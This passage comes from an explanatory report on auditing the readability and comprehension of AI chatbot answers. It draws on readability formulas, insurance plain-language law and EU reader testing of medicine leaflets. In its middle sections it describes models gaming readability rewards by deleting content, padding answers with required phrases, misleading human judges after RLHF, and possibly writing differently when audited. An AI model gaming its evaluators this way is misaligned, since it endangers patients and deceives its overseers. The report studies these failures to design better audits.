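The ten-word version easily meets a sixth-grade readability limit, but someone who followed it day and night would take 12 tablets instead of eight. The complete three-sentence version scores slightly better, so a writer doesn't have to leave out the dose limit to get a good score. But both versions score so well that a reviewer looking only at the numbers would have no reason to suspect that one of them was unsafe.

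Ágústsdóttir and colleagues give one of the clearer measures of how often this happens. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group checked each summary against Cochrane's guidance. Both were co-authors of the study, but they did not know who had written which summary. ChatGPT's summaries failed to describe the limitations of the evidence adequately in 13 of 36 assessments, compared with 23 of 36 for the published human summaries. ChatGPT's result came after careful work on the prompt, since several early versions had led it to omit content or alter the meaning.

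*FactPICO* (2024), an evaluation of AI summaries of medical evidence, found a clear trade-off between simplicity and factual accuracy. Of the three models, Alpaca simplified the text least well, but its summaries were the most accurate. GPT-4 and Llama 2 added false information more often, and Llama 2 was the least accurate overall. All three models are now old, and newer ones may handle the trade-off better.

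There is some evidence that simplified AI summaries are accurate, at least for the claims they carry over from the source. Chan and colleagues tested individual claims using GPT-5.2 as an LLM judge, after checking it against medical annotators. When GPT-5.2 wrote a summary without tailoring it to a reader, the source supported about 98% of the simplified claims. A search of medical literature confirmed only 64% of the explanations that the model had added from its own knowledge, and 51% when the model was given a profile of the reader. An unconfirmed claim isn't necessarily false, because the judge had only five short extracts for each. Still, the kind of addition that seems to help readers most is also the hardest to verify.

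This type of check also misses omissions. If a summary drops the sentence about liver disease, the source may still support every remaining claim. Finding the omission requires checking each claim in the source against the summary. Google's system made both comparisons while the team was developing the simplifier, and the researchers used their judgement to set the penalties at two points for a missing claim and four for an invented one. That weighting may be sensible for a news article, but for a prescription the missing claim could be the important one.

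Simplification can also lose meaning in subtler ways. Scientists in the 2026 study of simplified summaries warned that replacing a term such as "NP-hard" with a general phrase made the text easier to read but less precise. "Very difficult", for example, loses the term's exact mathematical meaning. Githinji and colleagues asked several models to simplify biomedical abstracts and told them not to summarise. They found that Mistral's outputs often included statements that it had left out superfluous details. Whether a detail is superfluous depends on the reader, and a patient with liver disease needs the warning even if other readers don't.

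### Do warnings change what people do?

The disclosure laws rest on a similar assumption, that a required sentence changes what users believe. Experiments on whether warnings change how people act have had mixed results.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people difficult questions from the American law school admission test. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and answered again. Some saw advice that ended with a fixed reminder to "verify this information", and others saw advice that highlighted the words the model had given a low probability. The results below cover cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

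| What people saw | Followed the advice when it was right | Kept their own answer when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 44% |
| Advice with a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |

The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and resisting bad advice. The highlighting made people more sceptical of both. When advice is right half the time, the harm from rejecting good advice is about as large as the benefit from rejecting bad advice. If the advice were right nine times out of ten in such cases, then at the same rates people would make the correct choice 53% of the time with highlighting and 64% without it.

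The reminder's benefit did not extend to a second task, in which people guessed the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions on either task. Participants saw the reminder only a few times, and Bo and colleagues expect that people who see the same sentence under every answer will learn to ignore it.

Other studies rely on self-reports, which are much weaker evidence. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate how much a disclaimer had influenced their opinion of a short text. The average was 3.40 out of 5 for a bold disclaimer and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Since people gave a middling rating to a disclaimer that did not exist, they evidently can't report a disclaimer's influence reliably. Todkar describes a paradox in which disclaimers make an AI seem more trustworthy because it appears honest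 about its limits. That is plausible, and one respondent said so, but the ratings do not establish it.

Denecke and Gabarron (*But it sounded confident*, 2026) surveyed 115 people about 15 invented exchanges with a medical chatbot. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, and a tentative tone made little difference to how they saw the chatbot. More than a third thought that inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate. The exchanges differed in several ways at once and everyone saw them in the same order, so the survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer.

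These studies mostly concern warnings that the AI may be wrong. California's rule for patient messages and the EU's rule for chatbots instead require a notice that the text comes from an AI, which could have different effects. Such a notice at least gives readers information they often lack, since assessors in the Cochrane study correctly identified ChatGPT's summaries only 20% of the time.

### Expressions of doubt

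An audit that counts hedges treats them all alike, even though readers respond differently to different hedges. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

Their own experiment used other ways of showing doubt. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Some people saw only the answers, and others also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or coloured highlighting on individual words.

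A display meant to encourage caution can have the opposite effect. The most detailed display, the highlighting, made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made users less likely to search the web or open the links, apparently because people relied on the scores instead of checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, though the questions were very hard for people without medical training, which may have hidden a benefit.

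In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding an explanation to an AI's answer made people rely on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. So an explanation that seems to help readers understand a correct answer may also make an incorrect one more convincing. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Readers can benefit from a source only if it helps them check the answer.

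## What happens when a model is optimised towards the score?

A readability score becomes a target once a developer uses it to change a chatbot's answers rather than just describe them. The simplest way to do so is to name a grade level in the prompt. The developer can also have the model write several drafts of each answer and keep the one with the best score, or build the score into training so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* notes that automatic measures already serve both to choose among a model's outputs and to reward it in training.

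All of these cost far less than human redrafting. An insurer that rewrites a policy pays drafters and lawyers for each version, but a model can produce another version in seconds, so a developer can afford thousands of attempts.

### Full stops at random

Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) showed in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* that improving a score can take very little work. They made mechanical edits, ignoring meaning, to news sentences that five computer programs had simplified. One edit put a full stop at a random point in a sentence, and another replaced the longest word with "the". The table shows the results for Dress-Ls, one of the best of the five programs.

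| Edit to the program's output | Flesch-Kincaid grade | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Full stop added to 10% of sentences | 4.54 | 0.233 | 0.363 |
| Full stop added to every sentence | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Full stop added and longest word replaced in every sentence | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

BLEU and SARI measure how closely a text matches simplifications that people wrote, and higher scores are better. Dress-Ls already led the other programs on both but not on grade level. Adding full stops to a tenth of its sentences put it first on all three.

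Under the harshest edit, "The committee rejected the proposal because of its cost" might become "The the rejected the. Proposal because of its cost." The grade level falls from 8.9 to 4.5. Semicolons in an insurance exclusion lower the score by the same arithmetic, but a drafter would put them where a reader could tolerate them.

Nobody would publish sentences like these, and Tanprasert and Kauchak were more worried about unintended gains in the score. A program that happens to split a lot of sentences will get good grade levels whether or not the splits help readers.

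Their warning had limited effect. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found that Flesch-Kincaid was still the most popular measure in research on plain language summaries. Most of the eight readability measures they tested, including Flesch-Kincaid, correlated poorly with people's judgements.

### Asking for a grade level

Naming a grade level in a prompt moves the text in the right direction, but the result usually misses the requested level. In *REPQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) told 25 models to answer patients' questions at grade 6 without medical jargon. On questions that asked for advice, the models' average grade levels ranged from 2.8 to 9.0, and 18 of the 25 wrote more simply than requested.

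To check the content, the researchers gave each answer to another model, which had to use it to answer a multiple-choice question. This measures whether an answer contains the necessary information, not whether a patient would understand it. Qwen-2.5-32B, the model that wrote most simply, had 62% accuracy on the advice questions, while every other model reached at least 69%.

Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, asked three commercial models for reading passages at five difficulty levels. Each level was a band of grades, such as 6 to 8, and each passage's score was the average of four readability formulas. Only 21% to 32% of the passages fell within the right band. They were two or three grades too easy at the lowest levels and as much as 11.6 grades too hard at the highest. Qiu and colleagues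 tried higher targets on four other models and got answers that were too easy at every level, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the model and the prompt.

A one-sentence instruction to write at a given grade level therefore puts fairly weak pressure on the model, which otherwise writes much as it did before.

### Choosing and editing drafts until one passes

Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts optimises more strongly for the score. Suppose the scores and the clarity of a model's drafts both follow bell curves. The highest-scoring of ten drafts will then be, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean score but only *r* × 1.54 standard deviations above the mean clarity, where *r* is the correlation between score and clarity among the drafts.

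If *r* were 0.70, the figure Kincaid and colleagues quoted for formulas across a range of texts, the gain in clarity would be 1.08 standard deviations. But ten drafts of one answer vary much less than a range of texts, and the eye-tracking studies found that formulas do poorly at comparing two versions of a paragraph. If *r* were 0.1, the gain would be 0.15 standard deviations, hardly better than picking a draft at random. If the best-scoring drafts are the ones that leave out a warning, *r* could even be negative.

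Zhou and colleagues went further and had a program edit passages to bring their scores into the right band. The program scores a passage and asks the model for simpler or harder words, different sentence structures or both. It then scores the result and tries again, up to five times. Passages reached the right band in 92.5% to 98.8% of cases, after fewer than two rounds on average. Zhou and colleagues call these figures "close to tautological" as evidence about difficulty, since the program keeps editing until the score is right.

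Each accepted passage used between about 8,800 and 19,600 tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for model use. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the most expensive passage would cost about ten cents, which an editor paid $30 an hour earns in 12 seconds.

The program also rejects edits that lose too much content. It looks for the original passage's names, numbers and keywords in the new version and combines the shares that survive:

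Fidelity = 0.45 × names + 0.35 × numbers + 0.20 × keywords

Zhou and colleagues added this check because deleting a difficult name or a long number is the easiest way to improve a grade level. The minimum score is 0.72, or 0.85 for some edits. A version that keeps every name and keyword but only a fifth of the numbers scores exactly 0.72, so it could pass the lower minimum. In practice the average was 0.92 or 0.93. But the check doesn't cover whether the surviving numbers still mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues point out that changing "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" would pass.

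### Readability as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the outputs with high rewards more likely. A readability formula is a convenient reward because it can score any text. Qiu and colleagues, for example, could train a model on 36,060 health questions without reference answers.

*Keep it Simple* (2021) used the Flesch-Kincaid grade as part of a training reward because it was easy to compute. It could use Lexile, a commercial score, only to evaluate the results, because Lexile's software is not public.

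A reward is also easy to get wrong. *RAG-RLRC-LaySum at BioLaySumm* (2024), which describes a system for summarising biomedical papers for the public, gives a formula for a reward based on how far a summary's Reading Ease is from a target. As printed, the formula gives 0 to a summary exactly on target and nearly 1 to one far from it. This is presumably a misprint, since the paper describes the reward as penalising large deviations, but the same error in the training code would reward the model for missing the target.

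*Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels* (Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer, 2023) tested a correctly formulated reward of this kind on news summaries. It also tested a lookahead method, in which the system drafts possible continuations as it writes and favours words that lead towards the requested score. Crowd workers compared summaries three at a time, and the researchers turned their choices into ratings like those used in chess, with every method starting at 25. The table shows the results for a requested Reading Ease of 90, which is suitable for an 11-year-old.

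| Method | Reading Ease | Rating for readability | Rating for informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 67.6 | 33.4 | 21.2 |
| Instructions and a readability reward | 77.8 | 34.7 | 7.9 |
| Instructions and lookahead | 83.2 | 30.4 | 16.3 |

The reward raised Reading Ease by ten points, but the readability rating rose by only 1.3, which is within the margin of error, and informativeness fell sharply. Lookahead produced the best Reading Ease score but the lowest readability rating. The model was small and is now old, but newer experiments have found similar problems.

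In *RLDE*, Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026) trained a system to edit essays by inserting, deleting or replacing words. Most of the essays were written by learners of English. The system's reward combined Reading Ease, grammar and fluency with a penalty for losing meaning. They then trained it again without that penalty.

| Training reward | Gain in Reading Ease | Length compared with the original | Meaning retained | Errors corrected |
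|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 10.1 | 97% | 93% | 56% |
| Without it | 14.2 | 55% | 62% | 19% |

Without the penalty, the system deleted nearly half the text, which improved its Reading Ease score. An auditor who saw only those scores would have chosen this damaged version. The penalty helped, and human evaluators gave the full system 4.9 out of 5 for preserving meaning.

Qiu and colleagues' results are more mixed. Their reward fell as an answer's grade level moved further above or below 6, and as the share of medical terms rose. A version whose reward specifically targeted those terms lowered grade levels by 41% on average and the share of medical terms by 73%. The table compares this version with prompting alone on questions that asked for advice.

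| Model | Method | Grade level | Medical terms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 5.2 | 2.7% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Training | 5.4 | 1.4% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Prompt | 3.6 | 2.3% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Training | 5.3 | 0.9% | 75% |

Llama used fewer medical terms after training, but its answers became less accurate. Qwen's answers became more accurate, probably because the prompt had made it write far too simply and training brought it back towards grade 6. Rewarding a suitable reading level therefore seems safer than rewarding the lowest possible grade.

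A patient might not notice these failures. When asked about cholesterol drugs, the trained model named statins but merged the other classes, such as fibrates and niacin, into one vague sentence. This improves the score by shortening the text and removing medical terms, but a patient whose doctor has prescribed a fibrate would learn nothing about it.

### Other automatic rewards

The problem takes a different form when the measure changes. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) describes a reward based on SARI, the measure whose score the random full stops barely changed. Overlong answers often scored higher than the same answers cut short, because the extra words gave them more chances to match the human version. The researchers had to penalise length, whereas Parkar and colleagues had to penalise deletion.

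Required-phrase checks have the same weakness. In an example from *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a model had to write a scientific abstract that matched eight specifications, such as the research area, the organism and the type of experiment, and another model checked each one. After training, the model wrote a very short summary that mentioned every item and scored eight out of eight, although it was nothing like a proper abstract. A chatbot could similarly include every required disclaimer without fitting any of them to the patient's question.

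### Cleverer graders have preferences too

Replacing the formula with a model that processes the meaning of the text may not solve this. LLM judges match human difficulty ratings better than formulas do on many collections of ordinary text, but they also respond to features that have little to do with quality.

*Readability Reconsidered* found that a judge rating texts from 0 to 100 tended to give lower ratings to texts with numbers and named entities, such as "The Barber of Seville". A model trained to raise this judge's ratings could do so by leaving out important numbers, such as how many tablets a patient may take in a day.

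Judges can also favour difficult prose. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) covers 99,277 articles from the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of British university research. Three ChatGPT models scored each article from its title and abstract. Abstracts with higher Flesch-Kincaid grades tended to get higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of 34 subject areas. The expert scores showed the same pattern in only nine areas and the reverse in six.

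In a sample of 500 articles in clinical medicine, the grade level correlated at 0.33 with ChatGPT's scores and at 0.12 with the expert's. The expert scores for individual articles were Thelwall's own, so this comparison rests on one person's judgement. For the full collection, the researchers had only departmental averages, which makes the correlations for experts look weaker. These are only correlations, and good research may need more technical abstracts. But if ChatGPT rewards complexity itself, a researcher could gain marks by lengthening sentences, whereas an insurance drafter shortens them.

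Training can also encourage length and self-praise. Many developers train with a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that reward models for creative writing often favour longer answers and those that end by explaining their own merits. After training on one such reward, a model's added explanations were equivalent to 22% of the length of its responses, versus 4% for a model trained with a different kind of reward that compared responses.

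*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a model trained on the grades it gave its own stories. The model became more repetitive, scoring 13.6 on a repetition measure, up from 11.5, and it sometimes put stray symbols in the middle of a sentence. A better-designed reward lowered the repetition score to 7.5, so these faults are not inevitable.

### Training on human approval

Human judges can tell when a text is full of random full stops, so their approval should be a safer target for optimisation. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models from Meta and DeepSeek. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually trains a model to score well on a reward model, which has learned from human ratings.

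In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers used two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers. In another task, the model wrote computer programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more when they were right.

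| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | People's error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. Without being instructed to mislead, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that passed the tests people tended to try but failed others.

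The programming reward was a valid measure that did not stay informative. People usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest ones. Before training, this reward was excellent by the usual standard for an automatic grader, because its correlation with people's verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63).

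The models were small and the judges had little time, so the results may not apply to newer models or more careful judges. But the experiment casts doubt on whether a developer can fix a readability score by asking users if they found the answer clear. A model can also be trained to get users to say yes, and people who read Google's simplified passages were already more confident in subjects they did not seem to understand any better.

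### How far the comparison with insurance law goes

A statute and a training reward both favour a higher score, and the easiest ways to raise it are often changes that readers don't need, such as adding a semicolon or leaving out a drug name. New York's law and Parkar and colleagues both try to prevent this with a second requirement. The law says that a policy must be "clear and coherent" as well as score 45, and Parkar and colleagues penalise lost meaning.

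But insurers had reasons other than the law to write clearly, such as the Automobile Club of Michigan's wish to attract customers. A system in training has no such separate incentive to be clear unless its developer builds one into the reward or one remains from earlier training.

A regulator can also read the same policy that the policyholder will receive, while an auditor can only sample a chatbot's answers. If 300 randomly chosen answers contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a chatbot that gives 100,000 answers a month might produce 1,000 bad ones. This estimate holds only if the auditor's questions resemble the ones users ask.

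A developer can also retrain a model to score well on the check. An insurer that adds semicolons changes one policy, but training a model towards short sentences may change how it writes about everything, including subjects the audit never covered. If the developer updates the model after the audit, users may get answers from an untested version.

Unlike a policy, whose wording is fixed, a model may behave differently when it is tested. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If the model's training questions resembled the audit's, it may write simply for the auditor but less simply for a user who asks in an unusual way. Auditors can sometimes learn more from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but that reasoning may be incomplete.

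AI outputs are also easier to test and correct than legal documents. An auditor can put the same question to a chatbot 1,000 times, reword it, and see how the answers change, but a regulator can't ask an insurer to write the same policy 1,000 times. A developer who discovers that a model has been deleting drug names can change the reward and retrain the model, while a loophole in a statute may last for decades because legislators have to amend the law.

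## What could an auditor measure instead?

An auditor can also give a text to the people who will use it and find out what they understood. This takes longer than running a formula, but drug companies in Europe have done it for about twenty years, and legal scholars have proposed it for insurance policies.

### Medicine leaflets in the European Union

A 2004 amendment to the EU's medicines directive requires the leaflet in a medicine pack to reflect consultations with the patients who will use it, so that it is legible, clear and easy to use. The directive sets no readability score. The European Commission's 2009 guideline on leaflets describes one way to comply.

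An interviewer gives the leaflet to one person at a time and asks 12 to 15 questions about the points that matter most for safe use, such as what to do after missing a dose. The person has to find the answer in the leaflet and then explain it. After a pilot with a few people, the company tests ten readers, fixes any problems and tests ten more. The target is for 90% of readers to find the information and 90% of those to understand it, or 81% overall. Under the guideline, this means 16 of the 20 readers must do both. Each question has to meet the target separately, so good results on storage can't make up for a bad result on overdoses.

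Failures to find information and failures to understand it need different repairs. If readers can't find the advice on missed doses, the leaflet needs a better heading. If they find it but misread it, the sentence needs rewriting. Learning which repair is needed takes fairly little time, since twenty interviews of up to 45 minutes each add up to at most 15 hours.

Twenty people are too few to measure comprehension precisely. If 70% of all patients would answer a question correctly, the leaflet has a 24% chance of passing on that question. A company that retested the same leaflet on new readers would have a 56% chance of passing within three attempts. Good leaflets can also fail. If 90% of patients would answer each of 15 questions correctly, the leaflet has only about an even chance of passing on all 15, assuming the results are independent. But the method works well for finding faults. If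 one reader in five misunderstands a sentence, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the first ten readers will.

Critics also object that companies need to test a leaflet in only one EU language, so most Europeans read a translation that nobody tested. Much of the wording comes from an official template, which a company can't freely change even if readers stumble over it. In 2017 the Commission reported that many leaflets were still too complex, especially for older people and people who read poorly, and recommended involving patients more. So reader testing hasn't made leaflets easy to read, but the EU has shown that a regulator can require it for thousands of products.

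The United States does something similar for nonprescription medicines. *Read But Not Understood* cites guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, the medicines regulator, which expects companies to study how well consumers understand a proposed label.

### What test results could do in court

American courts usually interpret ambiguous wording in an insurance policy against the insurer that drafted it. In 2010 the law professor Michelle Boardman proposed a "tested language defense". As *Read But Not Understood* summarises it, an insurer accused of ambiguity could present evidence that consumers had understood the wording when the insurer tested it.

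Boardman's defence would give insurers a legal benefit from writing clauses that customers can follow. *The Unpredictability of Insurance Interpretation* (Boardman, 2019) explains why the present rule often fails to produce clearer policies. An insurer that loses a case at least learns what the disputed words mean in that state's courts. It may prefer to keep those words, even if customers still can't follow them, and pay the claims and raise its premiums, because new wording could start new disputes. For example, business customers were claiming for lost computer data by 1983, but the industry's standard liability policy didn't say until 2001 that electronic data was not "tangible property".

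Testing comprehension would also force courts to decide how much understanding is enough. Boardman cites a survey by Omri Ben-Shahar and Lior Strahilevitz in which people read an unambiguous clause and a short set of facts. Only 65% correctly answered that the policy did not cover the loss, while 22% thought it did and 13% were completely uncertain. An insurer could cite this result as proof that most people understood the clause, and a policyholder as proof that a third did not.

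*Read But Not Understood* would let policyholders use the same kind of evidence. Courts already accept surveys of consumer confusion in trademark cases, and they could similarly refuse to enforce a term if a survey showed that typical consumers couldn't understand it. There is some precedent in a 1947 case, where a federal appeals court refused to give a life insurance application the technical meaning an underwriter might have given it, because ordinary customers wouldn't read it that way. But the judges relied on their own idea of an ordinary customer, and *Read But Not Understood* cites experiments in which judges overestimated how far laypeople agreed with them.

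The article concedes that the proposal has obvious problems. Each side can design a survey to get the answer it wants, and it is becoming harder to recruit representative respondents who take the questions seriously. Companies would also be less sure that their terms were enforceable, though the article replies that they could test the wording before selling.

But a company can test a text in bad faith. *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable* (Blasie, 2024) reports that when AT&T added a compulsory arbitration clause to its customers' contracts, it used market research to design the envelope, cover letter and contract so that most customers would not read the clause. An auditor therefore needs the questions and the raw results, not just a company's statement that it tested the text.

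### Which kind of standard leaves room for evidence

In *Regulating Plain Language* (2023), Blasie counted 776 plain language laws. He argued that lawmakers share the goal of making documents easier to understand, but their approaches differ so much that drafters struggle to find and follow all the rules. He proposed letting courts develop more of the law because he thought they were best equipped to create a standard. In 2024 he instead proposed a uniform statute requiring consumer contracts to be understandable to "the average intended consumer".

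Both proposals favour a standard in words over a score. Most plain language laws on consumer contracts already take this approach. Blasie classes about 76% of them as descriptive, 11% as readability standards, 7% as hybrids and 3% as lists of features. He also concludes that the laws have not significantly improved consumers' understanding, but his evidence is thin. He points out that scholars still find contracts incomprehensible and that legislators keep passing such laws, yet both could be true even if contracts had become somewhat clearer.

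Whether courts are the right body depends on what evidence they consider. Boardman notes that they don't gather evidence of what laypeople understand, and that the parties don't submit any. A judge who decides alone whether a clause is clear to the average consumer is guessing, and has spent a career learning to read such clauses. A descriptive standard works better with a reader test as the accepted way to prove compliance. The law then states the purpose, and the test provides evidence of understanding that a score can't. The EU's rule for medicine leaflets already works this way, and so could its duty to tell people "clearly" that they are dealing with an AI.

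### What each check measures

Besides asking readers, an auditor of AI outputs could have experts compare answers with a reliable source, or use simulated readers, which are language models that answer questions about a text in a reader's place.

| Check | What it measures | Main cost | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface score | Word length, sentence length or set phrases | Almost nothing | Split sentences, drop difficult words |
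| LLM judge | A model's estimate of quality | Small | Add features that the judge favours |
| User ratings | How clear the text seems | Small | Write fluently and confidently |
| Expert review | Errors and omissions | Expert time for every answer | Satisfy the expert and ignore the user |
| Reader interviews | Whether people can find and explain the main points | About 15 hours per text | Ask easy questions, retest until the text passes |
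| Reader test with a comparison group | What the text adds to what people already know | Hundreds of readers | Recruit well-educated readers, avoid difficult subjects |
| Simulated readers | Whether a model can answer from the text | Small | Use wording that suits the model |

Avoiding difficult subjects is the hardest kind of gaming to detect in a reader test. Boardman argues that some insurance coverage can't be made clear to most laypeople. Her example is the "ensuing loss" clause, under which a policy still pays for covered damage that follows from an excluded event, such as a fire after an earthquake. Policyholders benefit from this clause, though many can't understand it. An insurer that had to pass a strict comprehension test might drop the clause and sell a simpler policy that covers less. A chatbot's developer could do the same by having the model refuse complicated questions, so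 an auditor should count refusals and report them alongside the comprehension results.

### Designing the audit

Suppose a hospital wants to audit a chatbot that answers questions from newly discharged patients. The auditor should start by listing what a patient must be able to do after reading an answer. For the painkiller described earlier, patients must know how often they may take two tablets, stop at eight a day, and ask a doctor before taking any if they have liver disease. The best way to test this is to ask patients about specific situations, such as "You have taken eight tablets by six in the evening and your knee still hurts. What do you do?"

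Pharmacists should write the correct answers from the prescribing information, not the chatbot's text. Otherwise, if the chatbot leaves out the warning about liver disease, nobody will ask about it. A second expert should check the answer key independently, because the homeowners' study had one answer wrong at first, and correcting it turned an apparent gain from reading the clause into a loss.

The auditor should also ask some questions that the text doesn't settle. *Read But Not Understood* tested a few ambiguous clauses. The hypothesis was that people who saw them would be more likely to recognise that there was no clear answer, but in at least some scenarios they were not. A patient who wrongly believes that an answer settles the matter may not call the clinic.

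The auditor should draw answers at random from the chatbot's records of real conversations, remove personal details, and keep the earlier part of each conversation, because the patient read that too. The developer should not choose the answers or know which ones the auditor will draw.

The readers should resemble the chatbot's users, including older people and people who read with difficulty, but an audit should not test only those groups. *Read But Not Understood* found no consistent difference in accuracy by income, race or experience with insurance, so trouble understanding policy wording seems widespread.

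The auditor then randomly assigns some readers to answer the questions without seeing the chatbot's text. The homeowners' study needed such a group to show that the clause made no difference in one termite scenario. A further group could read what patients would otherwise rely on, such as the hospital's printed leaflet. The homeowners' study team plans a similar comparison in which some readers can question a language model about the policy. In University of Michigan Law School's *5Qs Logue on New Research Suggesting Many Homeowners Dont Understand Their Insurance* (2026), the law professor Kyle Logue calls it an open question whether the model will help, since AI assistance has helped consumers in some settings and backfired in others.

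Finally, the auditor should report errors by how much harm they could do. The table shows invented results for two answers about the painkiller.

| What the reader would wrongly do | Consequence | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait six hours between doses instead of four | Avoidable pain | 8% | 2% |
| Call the clinic about a harmless side effect | A wasted call | 3% | 1% |
| Take more than eight tablets in a day | Overdose | 1% | 9% |
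| Any of these errors | | 12% | 12% |

The two answers would get the same average score, but answer B is much more dangerous. The hospital could set a separate limit for errors that might cause serious harm, so that good results elsewhere can't offset them. It should also record how confident the mistaken readers were, because someone who is unsure about a dose may ask a pharmacist before taking it.

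### How many readers the audit needs

The usual formula for the number of readers is:

Readers = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected share of correct answers and d is the margin of error. The 1.96 gives 95% confidence, because about 95% of sample results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. An auditor who expects 80% of readers to understand a text and wants a margin of error of 5 percentage points needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05², or about 246 readers. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many, 984.

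Comparing readers with people who saw no answer also takes more people, because both groups' results are uncertain. With 246 people in each group and scores near 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. Reducing it to 5 would take 492 people in each group. In the homeowners' study, 501 people answered the earthquake fire question with the clause and 326 answered it without. The difference was 25 points, with a margin of about 7.

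These figures are for a single text. If all 246 readers see the same answer, the auditor learns almost nothing about the chatbot beyond that answer. If each reader sees a different, randomly chosen answer, 246 readers are still enough to estimate the chatbot's average to within 5 points. But with only one reader per answer, the auditor can't tell whether the mistakes come from a few terrible answers or from many slightly confusing ones.

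Most audits would need several readers for each answer. Readers of the same answer tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra reader adds less information than a reader of a new answer would. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of readers by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Here m is the number of readers per answer, and ρ (rho) is how alike their results are, from 0 if sharing an answer makes no difference to 1 if they all succeed or fail together.

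The table assumes that ρ is 0.2 and that an expert charges $100 to write and check the questions for each answer. It also assumes that each reader is paid $20 an hour for 15 minutes and that the comparison group has one person for every reader.

| Readers per answer | Answers needed | Readers needed | Cost with comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 246 | $27,060 |
| 5 | 89 | 445 | $13,350 |
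| 10 | 69 | 690 | $13,800 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 | $18,000 |

The design with the fewest readers is the most expensive because somebody has to write questions for every answer. Even with unlimited readers per answer, the auditor would need at least 50 answers to reach a margin of 5 points. The real value of ρ may be quite different, and a small pilot would give a first estimate.

A random sample can give an accurate average and still miss rare failures. If 1% of a chatbot's answers are dangerous, a random sample of 69 has an even chance of containing none of them. The auditor should draw extra answers on risky subjects, such as drug doses, and have pharmacists check them before any reader sees them. When computing the overall average, the auditor should give those answers less weight, to match how often users receive them.

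### What surface checks are still good for

Surface scores are useful for deciding which answers to check, because software can score every answer a chatbot gives, while readers can test only a few dozen. If most answers score around grade 8 and a few score grade 16, an auditor could send those few to readers or a pharmacist. Very low scores deserve attention too, since an answer that leaves out a dose limit may be unusually short and simple.

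A search for a required notice works best when the hospital's software adds the notice automatically, in fixed words and a fixed place. The search then confirms that the software worked. Checking whether patients notice and understand the sentence takes a separate reader test, which the hospital could run once and repeat when the wording or layout changes. *Read But Not Understood* similarly suggests that regulators could require insurers to test a warning on consumers.

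An auditor can also use scores to detect changes in a chatbot. If the grade levels of its answers have a standard deviation of 3, the average of 10,000 answers is accurate to within about 0.06 of a grade. A jump from 8.0 to 8.5 after an update is almost certainly real, even though no patient would notice half a grade. The jump doesn't show whether the answers have become better or worse, but it is a good reason to repeat the reader test early. A steady average is weaker evidence that the chatbot hasn't changed, because an update could alter the medical content without affecting sentence lengths.

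All of this depends on nobody needing a good score. Once a hospital makes grade 8 the pass mark, or a developer trains the model towards it, unusual scores become rarer whether or not bad answers do. Even flagging outliers puts some pressure on a developer to avoid them, since the developer may get tired of explaining them. An auditor can check for this by sending readers a random sample of unflagged answers as well as the flagged ones. If readers make serious mistakes as often on the unflagged answers, the score no longer helps to find bad ones.

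### Simulated readers

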